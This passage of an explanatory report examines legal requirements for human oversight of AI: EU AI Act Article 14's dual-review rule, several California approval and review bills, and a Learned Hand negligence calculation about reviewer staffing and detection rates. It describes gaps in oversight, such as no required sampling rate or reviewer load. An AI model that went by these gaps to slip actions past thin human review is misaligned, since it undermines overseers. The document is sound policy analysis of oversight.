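It also does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety rules. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

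Article 14's only numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum work. If each reviewer independently caught 75.8% of errors, the two together would miss about 6%. The article doesn't specify how many errors reviewers must catch, how long they must look or how many cases one person may handle in a day.

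Technical standards could eventually supply such figures. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The rest were still in development. The Commission is also due to publish guidelines on applying Article 14 and the related requirements.

In the United States, the closest match to an approval gate is a California bill on critical infrastructure, *SB 833* (CalMatters, 2025). State agencies that use AI to run or control access to such infrastructure would need a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve every plan or action beforehand. If prior approval would be "substantially disruptive", the agency could review actions periodically instead. The bill sets no review frequency, sample size or standard for reviewer performance, so an agency could apparently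 comply by checking a handful of actions once a year. It would also require annual training and an annual assessment. A committee stopped the bill from advancing in August 2026.

A related bill covered gas and electricity companies. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026) describes requirements that qualified staff be able to override automated decisions, and for human review and approval in certain circumstances. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) shows that the bill moved to the inactive file in May at its author's request. The legislative session has since ended, so supporters of either bill would have to reintroduce it.

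California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026) reports that the act would require a person to review and corroborate any decision to dismiss or discipline an employee if the decision relied mainly on an automated system.

Some of these rules do set a review rate, in that a person must look at every decision of a certain kind. None sets a sampling rate, a maximum reviewer load or a minimum probability of detection. A company with d at 13.6% could satisfy a requirement for human approval just as well as one with d at 90%. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, criticises laws of this kind for requiring a person to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee the system. Mitchell and colleagues make much the same complaint about governance frameworks.

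Courts may fill part of this gap through negligence law. Htin uses a formula associated with the American judge Learned Hand, under which a company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose again that reviewer time costs $1 a minute and a harmful action costs $500. Each day, another full-time reviewer would cost $480 and prevent at most about $56 of harm by enlarging the sample. A second reader for the irreversible actions would cost about $111 a day and prevent about $367 of harm if the readers' errors were independent. By this test, the company could defend not hiring another full-time reviewer but would struggle to justify having no second reader. Real cases are harder to judge because a court would have to estimate these figures after something had gone wrong.

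Htin also warns that individual overseers may be blamed for failures of the whole system. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. In the example, the four reviewers approve 3.9 harmful actions a day, or about one each, even when they perform as the company expects. If one of those approvals leads to a lawsuit, the records of load and seeded detection will help show whether the reviewer was careless or had been given a task that nobody could do reliably.
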